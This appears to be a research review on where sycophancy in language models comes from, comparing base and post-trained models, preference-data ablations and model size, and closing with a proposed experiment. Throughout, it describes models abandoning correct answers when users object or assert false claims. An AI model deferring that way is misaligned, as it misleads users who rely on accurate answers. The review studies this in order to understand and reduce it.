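The initial gap, gap₀, measures how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, and the push is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as gap₀.

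Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the user's suggested answer 20%, while a post-trained model gives them 95% and 1%. Suppose also that the user's claim divides the odds of the correct answer over the suggested one by five in both models, which lowers the log odds by ln 5, or about 1.61.

| Model | Odds before | gap₀ | Push | gap₁ | Odds after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
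| Base | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 1.61 | −0.51 | 0.6 to 1 | Switches |
| Post-trained | 95 to 1 | 4.55 | 1.61 | 2.94 | 19 to 1 | Keeps its answer |

The claim influences both models equally, but a test that counts changed answers would identify only the base model as sycophantic. The larger gap would also make it just as hard for a user to correct a wrong answer.

Yao and colleagues found that post-training typically widened the gap by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy usually changed much less. Post-trained models therefore often changed their answers less than their base models did, even though the claims pushed them at least as hard.

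Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons on four datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same claim had the stronger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. Merely mentioning an option, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement, so some of the influence of these claims was not deference.

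Research on a model's internal components also suggests that sycophancy relies partly on components formed in pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between words) that most influence sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of the ten most influential heads in the early layers were the same before and after instruction tuning, as were nine of the ten in the late layers. The early heads had more than twice as much effect after tuning.

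### Giving way in conversation

Yao and colleagues got a different result when the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason or alternative answer. To compare models at equal firmness, they sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by gap. Base models abandoned at most 20% of answers in nearly every group. Most released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers, and released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

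Sycophancy appeared at different training stages in different models. In Tülu 3, it was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage, though the researchers excluded the base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The evidence that base models mostly keep their answers therefore comes from three models.

It also holds only for bare objections. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time, no matter how firm its answer was. A base model may therefore resist a vague objection but go along with a specific claim. This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues, who found that the same base model gave up 59% of its correct answers. Their rebuttals argued for another answer and sometimes cited evidence.

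### Changing the preference data

The effect of preference training on Olmo 3 also depends on the test. Blank, Ying and colleagues (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026) challenged correct answers to 1,000 general-knowledge questions with 11 short objections. The 7B model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points from SFT to DPO, but their stronger rebuttals had already succeeded 60.5% of the time after SFT.

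Blank and colleagues then ran an ablation on Olmo 3's preference pairs. In about half of these pairs, the preferred response comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. When they trained Olmo 3 on that half alone, it gave way 35% of the time, and the rate fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Olmo 3's size, starting checkpoint and prompts were the same in both runs, so the difference came from which model's responses were preferred.

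The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give way on this test. The researchers trained 15 students on different pairs of teachers and found that the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Yet the data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour, and an AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones.

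Tülu 3 confirms that the data used in a training stage matter more than the stage's name. Its original DPO data slightly reduced sycophancy, but replacing the responses in that data with ones from the two Qwen models more than doubled it.

This weakens one of Yang and colleagues' arguments against blaming preference training. They found that models see 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and that the datasets most associated with sycophancy belong to SFT. But DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so the amount of data and its average content don't reliably predict its effect. SFT on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

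The training recipe can also introduce effects of scale. A student of fixed size may become more sycophantic because its developer used a large teacher alongside a small one. Comparing these two teachers doesn't isolate the effect of size either, since Qwen's developers post-trained them differently.

### Size and post-training together

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) comes closest to a broad factorial experiment. It covers 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each model received wrong claims alongside questions it could answer correctly.

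The instruction-tuned model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs, measured by how often the most effective kind of claim changed its answer. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. Post-training therefore seems to help large models resist false claims but sometimes make small ones more vulnerable.

De Marez and colleagues separated how firmly a model holds an answer from how much it is influenced, much as Yao and colleagues did. The typical gap grew by 2.9 from the smallest to the largest model in a family among base models, and by 7.7 among instruction-tuned ones. Much of the larger models' resistance thus comes from holding correct answers more firmly, which may reflect better knowledge as well as a weaker disposition to please.

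The families include Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, in which the different sizes weren't all trained with the same recipe. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides better-matched evidence from 741 checkpoints in 30 lineages. Huang and Cai gave each model an answer it had supposedly just written, then had the user disagree. Their score is the percentage of answers the model changed after disagreement minus the percentage it changed after a neutral remark.

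These are scores on factual claims, with each conversation formatted as plain text. The last two columns give the interaction between model size and post-training, the first using plain text and the second using each model's own chat format.

| Post-training | Small model, base to final | Large model, base to final | Interaction | Interaction, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct (7B and 32B) | 39 to 50 | 35 to 29 | −17 | −19 |
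| Tülu 3 (8B and 70B) | 6 to 12 | 20 to 13 | −13 | −18 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B and 70B) | 6 to 22 | 20 to 9 | −27 | −36 |
| Hermes 3 (8B and 70B) | 6 to 25 | 20 to 16 | −23 | −15 |

Post-training made every small model yield more, and in plain text it made every large model yield less. This agrees with De Marez and colleagues and means that size has no single effect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model yielded more than the 8-billion one, but after Meta's own post-training, the larger model yielded less than the smaller one.

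Three of the four rows start from the same two Llama base models, so they are not independent evidence, and one unusual pretraining run could affect all three. Each cell also comes from only one training run. The Olmo 3 row is the best-matched comparison because both sizes had the same post-training data, but the 7B model was pretrained on about five times as many tokens per parameter as the larger model.

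Huang and Cai planted both true and false answers, so their score also counts changes from a false answer to a true one. When they used moral judgements instead of facts, the same post-training made the 7B Olmo 3 model yield less.

### Why the studies disagree about base models

A base model has no built-in conversation format, so researchers have to choose one. Yang and colleagues used plain text and filtered out incoherent responses, while Yao and colleagues used the chat format of the instruction-tuned version.

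The prompt format can affect a base model's score as much as post-training does. In Huang and Cai's factual test, the 7B Olmo 3 base model scored 39 in plain text and 26 in the chat format, while the final Instruct model scored 50 and 49. Post-training therefore added 11 points in plain text and 23 in the chat format, and almost all of that difference comes from the base model's sensitivity to format.

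Models labelled "base" can also differ in the training they have had. In Huang and Cai's moral test, Olmo 3's score jumped from 24 to 59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. Apertus 8B's score stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27. Researchers who count everything before SFT as pretraining would trace the behaviour to pretraining in Olmo 3 and to SFT in Apertus, even though instruction data may have played a part in both.

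### Does sycophancy grow with size?

The early studies found more sycophancy in larger models, while the newer factual tests often find less. Both results could be right. Opinion questions have no correct answer for a model to stick to, and a larger model may be better at inferring what a person with a certain biography wants to hear. On factual questions, a larger model is more likely to have learned the correct answer.

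Sycophancy may follow a third pattern when users object to a model's answer in conversation. Blank and colleagues found that larger released models often gave in more to objections on questions that every model had first answered correctly. But they compared ten finished models from families whose training recipes vary with size, so the difference may come from the recipe rather than from size.

Yao and colleagues checked claims in the prompt at sizes up to 72 billion parameters. Above 7 billion parameters, size added little to the gap in base models, and the push did not shrink. They didn't repeat the conversational test at these sizes, so their finding that post-training creates this behaviour applies only to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

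### An experiment to settle the effect of size

The OLMo 2 base models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, are a practical starting point because their pretraining recipes are nearly the same. Their released assistants won't do, because each size had its own preference data and the sizes didn't all share the same SFT data. A researcher would need to repeat the post-training as follows:

1. Train every base model on the same SFT data. Choose the learning rate by one rule, and try at least two values at each size.
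2. Continue from each SFT checkpoint in two branches. One uses DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. The other is a placebo that uses the same pairs but chooses the preferred response at random.
3. Repeat all the post-training with three seeds. This gives 12 SFT models and 24 DPO models.
4. Test opinions, factual claims in the prompt, objections in conversation and personal advice separately. For the factual tests, use only questions that every model answers correctly, and report the gap and the push as well as the share of changed answers.
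5. Check that each model can tell which opinion a user holds.
6. Present every conversation in the same plain format, then repeat the tests on the post-trained models in their chat format.

For each form of sycophancy, the researcher can then fit the regression with size, recipe and their interaction, using the difference between real and placebo DPO as the effect of the preferences. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, post-training seeds changed refusal by 2.1 points. If seeds change sycophancy about as much, three seeds would give the interaction between two sizes a standard error of about 2.4 points, small enough to detect interactions as large as those in the Olmo 3 and Llama models.

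If larger models change fewer answers but the push stays the same, size has made them firmer in their answers but no less deferential. If the push changes with size, their deference has changed too. Researchers should report results with and without matching on the gap, because matching removes any effect of size that works through knowledge.

This experiment would measure the combined effect of model size and training length in the OLMo 2 recipe. Isolating the effect of parameter count would require training new base models, each with the same number of tokens per parameter and a complete learning-rate schedule. Repeating pretraining several times at the smallest size would show how much of the trend could be due to chance.
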